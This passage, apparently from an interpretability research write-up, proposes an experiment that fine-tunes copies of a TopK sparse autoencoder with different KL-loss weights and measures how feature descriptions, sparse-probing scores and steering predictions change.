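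A researcher could train one TopK SAE on squared error, then briefly train copies of it further with different weights on the KL term, including zero. TopK keeps L0 the same across the copies, and the common starting point keeps their dictionaries similar. The copy with zero KL weight shows the effect of the extra training alone. Karvonen's method takes little enough compute that the researcher could repeat the experiment with several seeds, sparsity levels and language models.

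Every copy would then need three kinds of score. For descriptions, the judge should see evenly sampled activations, and people should check some of its decisions. For concepts, the 113-data-set version of sparse probing is the best available choice. For the effect of acting on a feature, a person who has seen only the description could predict which tokens will become more likely when the feature gets stronger. The researcher could then check the prediction in the original model, without the SAE.

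If all the scores rise steadily as the KL falls, closer agreement makes features better. If they stay flat, the KL phase improves the modified model's predictions but barely changes its features. Braun and colleagues' comparisons at equal L0 suggest that scores for descriptions stay flat. The scores for acting on features seem the most likely to rise, because they depend on the decoder, which a KL phase can correct without changing when each feature is active.
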